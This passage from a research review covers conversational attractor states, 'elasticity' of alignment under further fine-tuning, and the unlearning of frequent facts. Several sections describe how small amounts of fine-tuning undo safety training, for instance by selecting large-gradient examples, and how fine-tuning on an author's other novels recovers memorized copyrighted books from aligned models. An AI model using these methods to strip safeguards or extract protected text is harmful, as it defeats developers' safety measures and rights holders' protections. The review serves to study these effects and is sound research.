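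These 200 conversations began with similar minimal instructions, so they are weak evidence that different starts converge. Automated safety tests provide better evidence because they gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of those interactions still reached the same state within 50 turns, but most did not. In the open-ended conversations, the copies reached the spiritual stage only when they had to continue. When they could stop, they did so after about seven turns, having exchanged thanks and discussed philosophy.

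A year later, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran a more controlled study, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, in which models debated 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. Conversations between copies of the same model began in a region shared by all the models and then moved towards a region characteristic of that model. The same pattern appeared when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

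One of their measures is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points:

separation = (spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres) ÷ spread of A

This is an expanded form of their formula, where B is the model that gives the lowest value. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate, and all the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2. The plotted paths, which separate as a conversation continues, are therefore better evidence than the scores.

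Ko and Geiping paired different models, which disturbed the conversation at every turn. This is harsher than a direct test of stability, which would insert one unrelated message into a settled conversation and check whether the old pattern returned. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended 27% of the way from its usual end point towards its partner's, and GPT-4.1 nano ended 67% of the way. Some models resist such pressure much better than others, but none returned to its usual end point. Ko and Geiping say they use "attractor-like" by analogy.

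The online post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a less formal test. When two copies of GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they tended to end up designing procedures and frameworks, whichever of five open-ended prompts they started from. The experimenter then told them not to design systems, write code or number their versions. They chatted normally at first, but by turn 22 they were building a branching decision procedure. When they were also told to talk about climbing, they stayed on the topic in three runs, although they analysed it in very technical detail. The habit partly survived these instructions, but the evidence is a handful of conversations that the experimenter judged by reading them.

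Other studies use "attractor" more loosely. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted models from several companies to attend to their own processing. The models' descriptions of this resembled one another more than their descriptions in control conditions did, which the paper calls an attractor dynamic. Similar answers to similar prompts are evidence of a shared tendency, but not of stability. *Mapping LLM attractor states* asked DeepSeek-V3 what it was "feeling" after each of 1,000 long conversations and sorted the answers into five clusters. The content of the conversation partly predicted the cluster, and the study did not test whether the model returned to a cluster after a disturbance.

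None of these studies measured how often the final themes occur in the training data, so there is no direct evidence that frequency explains them. Ko and Geiping describe another proposed explanation, in which each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner. If every turn made the tone 10% stronger, it would be about twice as strong after seven turns and 17 times after 30. A small bias could then dominate a long conversation even if the resulting style were rare in the training data. This explanation would also fit the mild endings of the conversations that Claude could leave early, but it remains untested.

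Versions of OLMo saved during post-training offer a partial check because they share the same pretraining. According to the post on funny attractor states, copies of the model repeated empty offers of help word for word after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then made the conversations more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five conversations turned into short, meditative exchanges, although the finished models had no single consistent end state.

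In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the experimenter suggested that long conversations gradually undo the effects of post-training and bring back the base model's behaviour. The repetitive early versions of OLMo fit that idea, but the later changes fit less well. Pretraining frequency alone can't explain why the end state changed from one stage of post-training to the next.

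## What alignment training does to strong memories

Long conversations may bring back a base model's behaviour, and there is a more formal argument that further training can do so too. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining distribution when someone trains it further, even on a small amount of data, a tendency they call elasticity. They study alignment training, the part of post-training that developers use to make a model behave as they intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests. Their argument would also apply to an overrepresented concept. If pretraining held a model in place in proportion to the amount of data behind it, later training could discourage the concept but would struggle to keep it suppressed.

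### Training as compression

Compression programs save space by giving short codes to likely content. In an ideal code, a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The training loss is this code length in different units, so a model with a lower loss on a dataset could compress it into a smaller file. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a model as a compressor of its training data and measure how well it has learned a dataset by the compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length.

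Their proof replaces the neural network with an idealized compressor. All text consists of two tokens, 0 and 1, so a dataset forms a tree in which each answer is a path and each branch has a probability. A model learns the branches perfectly down to a certain depth and nothing below it, and larger models reach deeper. When there are several datasets, the compressor works from a single pooled tree, in which each probability is an average weighted by the sizes of the datasets:

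pooled probability = (size₁ × probability₁ + size₂ × probability₂) ÷ (size₁ + size₂)

Suppose there is 130 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, roughly the ratio for Olmo 3, and an answer has a probability of 0.2 in the pretraining data and 0.9 in the alignment data. The pooled probability is (130 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 131, or about 0.205, which is barely higher than in the pretraining data alone.

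The theorem describes what happens when a small third dataset, which stands for the further training, joins the pool. As it grows, the compression rates of the other two datasets change at different speeds:

change for alignment data ≈ *C* × *k* × change for pretraining data

Here *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and *C* is a constant. The change is inversely related to dataset size, so what the model learned from the smaller dataset is more fragile. Ji and colleagues conclude that further training can damage alignment orders of magnitude more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

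The theorem holds when *k* is very large and the third dataset is much smaller than the alignment data. It also assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent and that the probabilities of answers in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main weakness of their theory. The size of the result depends on this distribution, because in their proof *C* is about 1/α², where α is a parameter that rises as the probabilities become more even. With *k* at 130, an α of 3 makes alignment about 14 times as fragile as pretraining, but an α of 10 makes it only 1.3 times as fragile. The proof assumes a large α, and the experiments did not measure α.

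Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both springs, and by Hooke's law each one stretches by the force divided by its stiffness. If the stiffnesses are 130 and 1 newtons per centimetre, a pull of 1.3 newtons stretches the stiff spring by 0.01 centimetres and the soft one by 1.3 centimetres. Stiffness times stretch is 1.3 for both. In the analogy, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness, and the change in the model's distance from that dataset's distribution plays the part of stretch:

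pretraining size × change in distance from pretraining = alignment size × change in distance from alignment

If further training changed the model's distance from the pretraining distribution by 0.01, it would change its distance from the alignment distribution by 1.3 (ignoring the constant *C*). The spring analogy is misleading in one respect, because a stretched spring pulls back when released, but a finished model doesn't move back towards pretraining on its own, since its weights change only when someone trains it.

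### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. The second, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model returns to that distribution faster when training is reversed.

Researchers tested resistance by fine-tuning a base model on a dataset and saving a snapshot after each third of it. Each snapshot then answered prompts that were not in the training data. The researchers trained the first snapshot on the second one's answers, which continues in the direction of the fine-tuning, and the second on the first one's answers, which goes backwards. They compared the training losses, taking a lower loss to mean an easier change.

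Going backwards, from a later snapshot to an earlier one, had a lower loss than going forwards in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the loss between the first and last snapshots was 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards. Some differences were tiny. For the same model on a dataset about truthfulness, one pair of losses was 0.1719 backwards and 0.1721 forwards.

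The result is consistent, but it has other possible explanations. Loss depends partly on how predictable a text is, so if early snapshots write more uniform answers, any model would learn them more easily. The later snapshot had also passed through the earlier state during training. No model was trained on the base model's answers, so the test shows only that a model can return to a recent state more easily than it can move to a new one. A pull from pretraining is one possible reason.

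The rebound test had two tasks, continuing film reviews and answering questions safely. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a small number of opposite examples and ended up worse. The decline later slowed in all the models. The researchers attribute the fast decline to rebound and the slow one to resistance, because by then the model is near its pretraining distribution.

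Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models, across sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had trained on more text. The same pattern appeared when the negative examples came first and when the reversal used a form of preference tuning.

Some of this would happen without elasticity. The second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so scores were bound to fall, and models that started higher had more room to drop. Neither this nor a pull towards pretraining predicts the most surprising result, which is that the models with the most positive training ended up with the lowest scores. If every model were returning to the same place, their scores should converge instead of crossing. The TinyLlama comparison is the closest to a test of the theorem because it uses snapshots of a single model with different amounts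 of pretraining. But snapshots with more pretraining are also more capable, so they may learn from new examples more quickly.

### Where the pooled model falls short

The theorem doesn't establish that a model returns to its pretraining distribution. In the formula, the compression rates of the pretraining data and the alignment data move in the same direction, whereas a model returning to pretraining would fit the pretraining data better and the alignment data worse. The theorem is therefore better support for a difference in how fast the two rates change than for a return. Ji and colleagues are also inconsistent about the direction of the change. They define their normalized rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means better compression, but they describe a lower value as better. Under the definition as written, both rates improve as unrelated data are added to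 the pool.

A more basic problem with the pooled compressor is that developers don't train language models on pretraining and alignment data mixed together. In the earlier example, the compressor gives the aligned answer a probability of 0.205, barely above its probability in the pretraining data. If real models worked this way, alignment training would have almost no effect. In practice it works well enough that users rarely see the base model's behaviour, because the alignment data come last and their updates are not averaged with those from pretraining. Pretraining data also contain relatively few exchanges between a user and an assistant, so the pretraining text that competes with the alignment data in a chat may be much less than the total.

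The order of training data affects what a model remembers. In the Hubble experiments, passages that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining left no measurable memory. An ideal compressor would have kept them as well as later ones, because it treats all the data as one pool, regardless of order. Ji and colleagues say they did not test elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment, because of the cost.

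Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied how the order of pretraining affects later suppression. They trained very small language models on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string or copying the last, with examples in the prompt showing which one to do. Some models got an equal mix of the tasks throughout. Others began with a nine-to-one mix that gradually became equal. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks.

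Models that had trained on an equal mix at first refused both tasks, while models with an uneven start mostly refused only the one they were supposed to. The comparison included only models that had learned both tasks, which was all 100 with an uneven start and 22 of 100 with an equal mix. The uneven start had led the models to handle the tasks in different parts of the network. When the researchers disabled one layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, these models could no longer copy the first symbol (2% accuracy) but could still copy the last (99%). In the models with an equal mix, accuracy fell to about 52% for the first symbol and 43% for the last.

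The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because one task made up about 70% of the overall training data for a model with an uneven start. But the refusals were selective whichever task the researchers chose, which the amount of data alone wouldn't predict. If large models behave the same way, how easily a developer can suppress a concept depends partly on whether the model learned it together with things the developer wants to keep.

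### A rebound without a pull from pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of rebound, based on gradient updates instead of compression. They track the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and divide the change from each round of supervised fine-tuning into two parts. The driving force depends on whether the new training data look more like the model's aligned answers or its unaligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current predictions. In the simplest version, where learning about one token doesn't affect any other, it is

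rebound = −*a* × *N*(aligned) + (1 − *a*) × *N*(unaligned)

Here *a* is the probability of an aligned answer. *N* measures how narrow a group of answers is. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens within that group.

Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time and always begins them with the same word, while its unsafe answers begin with any of ten equally likely words. *N* is then 1² = 1 for the safe answers and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the unsafe ones, and the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, a strong push away from safety. If the safe answers also began with any of ten equally likely words, the rebound would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. When the new training data are unrelated to safety, the driving force is small and the rebound has the larger effect.

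This formula includes neither the pretraining distribution nor the size of any dataset. The rebound also pushes a model that mostly gives unaligned answers towards alignment. In experiments with base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, models trained on safe answers quickly returned to their starting level when they were then trained on unsafe ones, however long the safe training had lasted. Models trained on misaligned answers returned just as quickly when trained on harmless ones.

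The researchers also tested the effect of narrowness with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training consisted of ordinary instructions. The formula may also apply to suppressing concepts. If so, a model that has learned one stock refusal for every request about Mario would stop refusing sooner than a model that has learned to decline in many ways.

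Reversing the training didn't erase its effects. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed them until their scores matched the original baseline, and then repeated the first kind of training. Models that had spent longer on the first stage learned faster the second time. The effect appeared with safe answers, misaligned answers, and positive or negative film reviews. The researchers call it rehearsal priming, which is unrelated to the priming that led models to call sand vermilion. A pull towards pretraining can't explain the effect on its own, because models with the same pretraining and the same score behaved differently depending on their training in between.

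Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces in a real language model, so the experiments show only that models behave as the formula predicts. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it may not hold for the much longer post-training of commercial models.

### The examples that undo alignment

Ji and colleagues describe elasticity at the level of whole datasets. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended it to single training examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They suspected that the examples with the largest gradients do the most to return a model to its pretraining distribution, because on those examples the aligned model's prediction is furthest from the answer it is supposed to learn.

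They calculated the gradient size for each example in Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned aligned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients closest to the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. Before fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe answers to 2.1% and 3.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, respectively. The table shows the results after fine-tuning. Its distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two models make identical predictions.

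| Model and training examples | Unsafe answers | Distance from base model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama, middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

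Training on the examples with the largest gradients damaged safety the most and left the models closest to their base versions. Measuring the distance from the base model gives more direct evidence of a return to pretraining than the falling scores in the rebound experiments do.

The size of the updates is only part of the explanation. In a longer experiment, Bach and colleagues trained Qwen on four tasks in a row. With ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 36.7% of its answers were unsafe. Gradient clipping, which shrinks oversized updates but keeps every example, reduced this only to 31.2%. Training on just the fifth of examples with mid-sized gradients reduced it to 10.2%, while training on a random fifth gave 31.1%.

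It is less clear that these examples specifically reverse alignment training. The researchers compared the direction of each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights back to the base weights. In some parts of the last layer, larger gradients pointed slightly more toward the base weights, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. There was no relationship in the middle layers, or in Llama's last layer as a whole.

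The examples suggest a simpler explanation. Answers in the examples with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in those with middling gradients, and many of the tasks were classification or questions with one short answer. Aligned models tend to write at length, so they give a one-word answer low probability, and training on it causes a large update. Training on such examples may mostly teach a model to answer briefly and directly. That could make it less likely to refuse and bring its predictions closer to those of a base model, even if it has no special tendency to revert to what it learned in pretraining.

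### Memorized books after alignment

Safety scores measure a model's general behaviour and are a poor guide to its specific memories. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of 81 copyrighted books they could recover from aligned models after further fine-tuning. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all commercial-scale models that normally refuse to recite long passages. The fine-tuning taught them to write a passage from a summary of its plot.

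Their main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in runs of at least five:

coverage = words inside at least one copied run of five or more words ÷ all words in the book

The researchers collected 100 attempts at each passage and counted matches anywhere in the book, excluding phrases that were already in the prompt and runs of only four words. If one attempt reproduces words 1 to 8 of a 200-word text and another reproduces words 6 to 15, together they cover 15 words, or 7.5%.

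Five-word runs also match by chance, since any novel contains phrases like "at the end of the". To measure this, Liu and colleagues compared books with text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% on the 81 books, below that baseline, and never copied more than 26 words in a row, so its output did not reveal that it had memorized them.

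For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning text came from the same author's other works, and average coverage rose to 35.2%. For the other 51, by 32 authors, the fine-tuning text was entirely novels by Haruki Murakami, and average coverage was 48.5%. The longest copied run had more than 460 words. Murakami's novels don't contain the text of the other authors' books, so the models must already have stored it in their weights, and alignment training had suppressed it without removing it.

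The averages overstate the extent of the copying. In the group of 51 books, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The long runs were concentrated in a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

Meta released both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the stages of training can be compared. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with a longest run of 2,680 words. Coverage ranged from 10.5% to 24.5% across books after instruction tuning, and from 49.7% to 80.3% after further fine-tuning on Murakami. The lowest score after instruction tuning is no higher than chance, so a test of the aligned model's output would have found no sign of some books, though it would have found parts of others. Text that the further fine-tuning did not restore may still be in the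 weights, because coverage measures only what the model wrote.

The choice of fine-tuning text made a large difference. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels recovered about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami did. Training on stories written by a language model raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the pretraining data. Woolf's novels are widely available online, so the models had almost certainly trained on them, while the synthetic stories were probably new to them.

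This fits the idea of a return to pretraining, but not the claim that any small perturbation will cause one. The synthetic stories taught the same task, but the memories mostly stayed hidden. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the content of the new data seems to matter more than continued training itself. The comparison is limited because it covers only one test book, and the synthetic stories differ from Woolf in style as well as familiarity. Repeating it with human-written novels published after the models' training ended would show which difference matters.

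The recovered text also shows that models reproduce some passages more readily than others. Of the runs of more than 20 words that GPT-4o copied, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described, compared with 21% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek. The misplaced passages tended to be similar in meaning to the requested ones. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced the same passage.

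### Popular books

Books with more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, had higher coverage. Liu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.704, which compares two rankings of the same items:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Suppose five books rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in popularity and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 in coverage. The differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no overall tendency for popular books to rank higher in coverage.

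The obvious explanation for the strong correlation of 0.704 is frequency, since people copy and quote popular books more. The three models also agreed closely on which books they reproduced most, with correlations of at least 0.90, as expected if they had trained on similar collections. Complete copies probably contributed too. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in at least one of two well-known pirated collections. About 90% of the recovered runs longer than 150 words had no exact match in two large collections of web text, but only about 13% were missing when the researchers ignored differences in punctuation and capital letters.

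But the number of ratings doesn't directly measure how many copies of a book are in the training data, and popular books may be easier to remember for other reasons. *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* have unusual names and settings, so a plot summary of either fits hardly any other book, while a summary of a quiet novel about a marriage could fit hundreds. Readers also tend to quote the lines they find most memorable, so distinctive wording can lead to more copies. If distinctive books are both more popular and easier to recover from a summary, the correlation would appear even if extra copies had little effect.

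Differences in fine-tuning may also explain part of the correlation between popularity and coverage. Most of the bestsellers were in the group of 51 books for which the fine-tuning text came from Murakami, and that group had higher coverage on average.

In the Hubble experiments, the number of copies mattered much more than a book's popularity, which suggests that frequency is the main cause. But Wei and colleagues used smaller models and did not choose books by how distinctive the writing was. To separate the effects of frequency and distinctiveness, researchers would have to insert distinctive and ordinary passages into pretraining the same number of times, apply the same alignment training, and compare how much of each they could recover.

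## Why frequent facts are harder to unlearn

Many memories survive alignment training, which is not surprising because, unlike unlearning, it doesn't target particular memories. If a large amount of pretraining data makes a memory harder to remove, as the elasticity hypothesis implies, frequent facts should survive even unlearning better than rare ones. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) found this both in small models trained on data about invented people and in a larger model's knowledge of the real world, though the reason is less clear.

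### What unlearning methods minimize

Most unlearning methods train on the forget set and the retain set together and minimize a combined loss:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss is usually the ordinary next-token loss on examples the model should still get right, and α sets its weight. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and Krishnan and colleagues compared three.

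Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the answer, so each update makes the right answer less probable without teaching the model a replacement. The reversed loss has no minimum, because cutting the probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss as much as a cut from 1 to one in a thousand.

SimNPO is a form of preference tuning that uses only rejected answers. It pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but eases off as the answer becomes improbable. In its simplest setting, the strength of its push relative to gradient ascent is

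2 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × *a*))

where *a* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and β controls how soon the push fades. With β at 0.1, the value used for the small models, the factor is 1 for a certain answer, 0.54 when *a* is −10 and 0.09 when *a* is −30.

Refusal training uses the ordinary loss, with "I don't know" as the target answer to every question in the forget set. The right answer becomes less probable only because the refusal becomes more probable.

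### Invented biographies

Krishnan and colleagues generated 10,000 people with random birthdays, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. For each person, they wrote six questions and a six-sentence biography, choosing every sentence of the biography from 50 templates. They then trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20 million to 210 million weights.

Half of the people formed the retain set. A sixth formed the frequent group, with ten biographies per person, each using newly chosen templates. Another sixth formed the rare group, with one biography per person, and the last sixth served to measure side effects. The models trained on everyone's biographies but only on questions about the retain set. By the end of training, they could complete almost any biography and answer about 80% of the questions about people outside the retain set, with little difference between the frequent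 and rare groups.

The researchers then made the model unlearn one kind of fact at a time, such as employers, for either the frequent or the rare group. They used only questions and answers for the unlearning but tested the model on the biographies as well, scoring how much of the correct wording appeared in its output.

In the smallest model, gradient ascent brought the score on the targeted questions below 20% for both groups. Frequency made no difference on these questions. But when prompted with the start of a biography, the model that had unlearned the frequent group kept about 20 points more accuracy than the one that had unlearned the rare group. Results were similar for other kinds of facts, larger models and SimNPO. Unlearning also lowered scores for people it was not meant to affect, by about 25% on questions and about 10% on biographies.

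Refusal training was the exception. Biography completion stayed above 98% for both groups, so the two groups could barely differ. Krishnan and colleagues note that "I don't know" never occurred in the pretraining data, and suggest that the models memorized it as a new response. In the terms used here, refusal training suppressed the facts in both groups without removing them.

As the models got larger, gradient ascent still made them fail the questions but left more of the biographies intact. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that removal becomes harder with scale. However, they unlearned the two larger models more gently, with a 60% lower learning rate and a retain weight of 25 instead of 20, which could explain some of the trend.

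A more important limitation is that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording. Each person in the frequent group had ten times as many biographies, but also ten wordings instead of one. Training on varied wording might help on the test, which used new combinations of templates.

### Capitals, books and other facts

To study facts learned from real text, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. They counted how often the subject of a fact and its answer occur in those data within 200 tokens of each other. "China" and "Beijing" do so about 28 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. They sorted the facts into three equal groups by count, unlearned up to 100 facts from the top or the bottom group, and used the middle group as the retain set. The table gives the median counts.

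| Kind of fact | Rare group | Frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed questions from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

One test reworded the questions. Another showed the model a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". For the same amount of damage to the model's other abilities, scores on the reworded questions fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Even when the scores for frequent facts fell as far, the true-or-false score stayed at 99% or above, so the model could recognize an answer it no longer produced. In OLMo, the gap also appeared with refusal training.

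Counting pairs of words is a crude way to measure exposure. Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello* was classed as rare because the question used the play's full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which occurs near his name only 128 times. Counts can also overstate exposure, since Jesus and Mary can appear in the same passage without any mention that she was his mother. Such errors would usually obscure a difference between the groups rather than create one. A bigger problem is that the frequent facts were not randomly selected. France is connected to far more of a model's knowledge than Kiribati is, so the comparison can't show that frequency itself made the facts harder to unlearn.

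### Why gradient ascent starts slowly

Frequent facts may be harder to unlearn partly because gradient ascent pushes more weakly against answers to which the model assigns higher probability. Gradient ascent reverses the push that training normally applies to the correct token's score but keeps its size, which is one minus the token's probability.

Suppose a question has only two answers, and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities. If *p* is the probability of the right answer, each step of gradient ascent lowers that answer's score by 0.1 × (1 − *p*) and raises the other score by the same amount. One step lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.898, but from 0.99 only to 0.98998.

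| Starting probability | Push on the first step | Steps until the probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | about 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 500 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | about 5,000 |

Each extra nine in the answer's starting probability (0.999 instead of 0.99, for example) multiplies the time gradient ascent takes to bring it down to about 0.5 by ten. From 0.5, the probability needs fewer than 30 further steps to reach 0.01, because the gradient grows as the probability falls. This acceleration makes gradient ascent hard to control. While Krishnan and colleagues were looking for good settings, OLMo collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

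Some researchers therefore use a weighted version. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes one that multiplies each token's loss by a power of its probability. With the first power, and treating the weight as fixed within a step, the push becomes *p* × (1 − *p*). At a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.0099 instead of 0.99, so the method barely affects nearly forgotten tokens and prevents the runaway at the end. At a probability of 0.99, the push is also 0.0099, about the same as the unweighted 0.01, so the weighting doesn't speed up the start.

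The slow start explains little of what Krishnan and colleagues observed, though it would protect frequent facts for a while if repetition makes a model more certain. In the biography experiment, the question scores for both groups fell at a similar rate, and the gap appeared in biographies, which the unlearning never used. The slow start also can't explain the gap that refusal training produced in OLMo. Refusal training pushes the model towards "I don't know", which is improbable at first, so its early updates are large however certain the model is of the right answer. A developer could also overcome a slow start with more steps, and common optimizers such as Adam shorten it anyway because they rescale small gradients.

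### Several routes to one fact

A model may also store a frequent fact along several routes. A person's employer might be retrievable from a question, from the opening of a biography, or from the name of the city where the person worked. Unlearning on questions would then close one route and leave others open. If unlearning closed each route independently with 80% probability, a fact with one route would survive 20% of the time and a fact with five routes 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

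This explanation fits the biography experiment well, since the frequent facts survived in a format that the unlearning had not covered. But a direct test of varied wording gave evidence against it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion weights on facts about invented people, stating each fact either in one wording or in several paraphrases. If paraphrases had created extra routes, the paraphrased facts should have been harder to unlearn, but they were as easy or easier to unlearn in 44 of 48 comparisons.

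For the comparisons, Wu and colleagues measured how selectively a model forgets. They divided its scores on the forget set and the retain set by their starting values and plotted one against the other as unlearning went on. The area under that curve is 0.5 if both scores fall at the same rate and approaches 1 if the model forgets only what it should. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, one method scored 0.60 after training on single wordings and 0.70 after training on paraphrases.

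The conflict with Krishnan and colleagues may come from what each study varied. Wu and colleagues paraphrased all the facts in a model, including those it was supposed to keep. Paraphrasing could have made the retained facts more robust, which would improve the measure even if the targeted facts were no easier to remove. The biography experiment changed only the targeted group. Nobody has yet paraphrased the forget set alone while holding the number of repetitions fixed, which would be the simplest test of the idea.

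Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied connections between facts instead of wordings in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They asked four models about Harry Potter and about US senators, and gave each prompt a score that rises with the number of people, places and things it names, especially those closely linked to central figures. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning by retraining the models to give generic continuations, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they were negative, between −0.14 and −0.25.

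Shah and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how deeply the two methods change the model. In their account, training on generic continuations suppresses the output but leaves the associations that lead to it intact, whereas gradient ascent repeatedly damages the weights that connected facts share, so well-connected facts would be lost first. When the researchers rewrote low-scoring prompts to name more characters, recall rose from 0.11 to 0.69 after training on generic continuations and fell from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent.

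This evidence is suggestive, but the score describes a prompt more than a fact. Naming extra characters gives the model more cues, and longer prompts are known to bring out more of what a model has memorized. The account also fits poorly with recall after gradient ascent and before any rewriting, which was 0.37 for the selected high-scoring prompts and 0.13 for the low-scoring ones. A negative correlation would suggest the opposite pattern.

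### Memorization, overlap and circuits

Frequency is one of several proposed predictors of how hard something is to unlearn, and verbatim memorization is another. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) applied gradient ascent to 32 passages that GPT-Neo models could easily recite. They stopped when the model correctly predicted an average of no more than 33% of the passages' tokens, as it would for text it had never seen. The average met this standard for successful unlearning, but the model still predicted more than 60% of the tokens in five passages and less than 10% in eight others. To make the results more even, they proposed applying gradient ascent only to the passages still above a set limit and updating the list after every pass.

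Krishnan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that memorization hinders unlearning. The experiment shows that forgetting is uneven, but since the model had memorized all 32 passages to begin with, it doesn't show that a stronger memory takes longer to remove.

Research on image classifiers defines memorization differently. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use this score for each training image:

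memorization = P(correct label | image in training data) − P(correct label | image left out)

A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero, because a classifier can label it correctly after training on other cats. An odd or mislabelled picture scores high. Most of the unlearning methods tested did worse on high-scoring images, leaving a model further from one retrained without them. However, the score picks out unusual examples rather than frequent ones. A picture with ten identical copies would also score near zero, since leaving one out changes almost nothing.

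*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) seems to contradict this. In its theory and its tests with small image networks, examples were easier to forget when the model had relied on noise peculiar to each one than when it had relied on strong features shared by many examples. With shared features, gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set push the weights in nearly opposite directions, so the updates largely cancel.

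The two results measure different kinds of difficulty. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely a model matched a retrained one, and unlearning an unusual example means undoing more. Chang and Khanna tested whether the updates could move the model away from its original state at all. Unlearning an unusual example might require a large change but do little harm elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also found unlearning harder when the model represented the forget set and the retain set in similar ways, which is consistent with Chang and Khanna's result.

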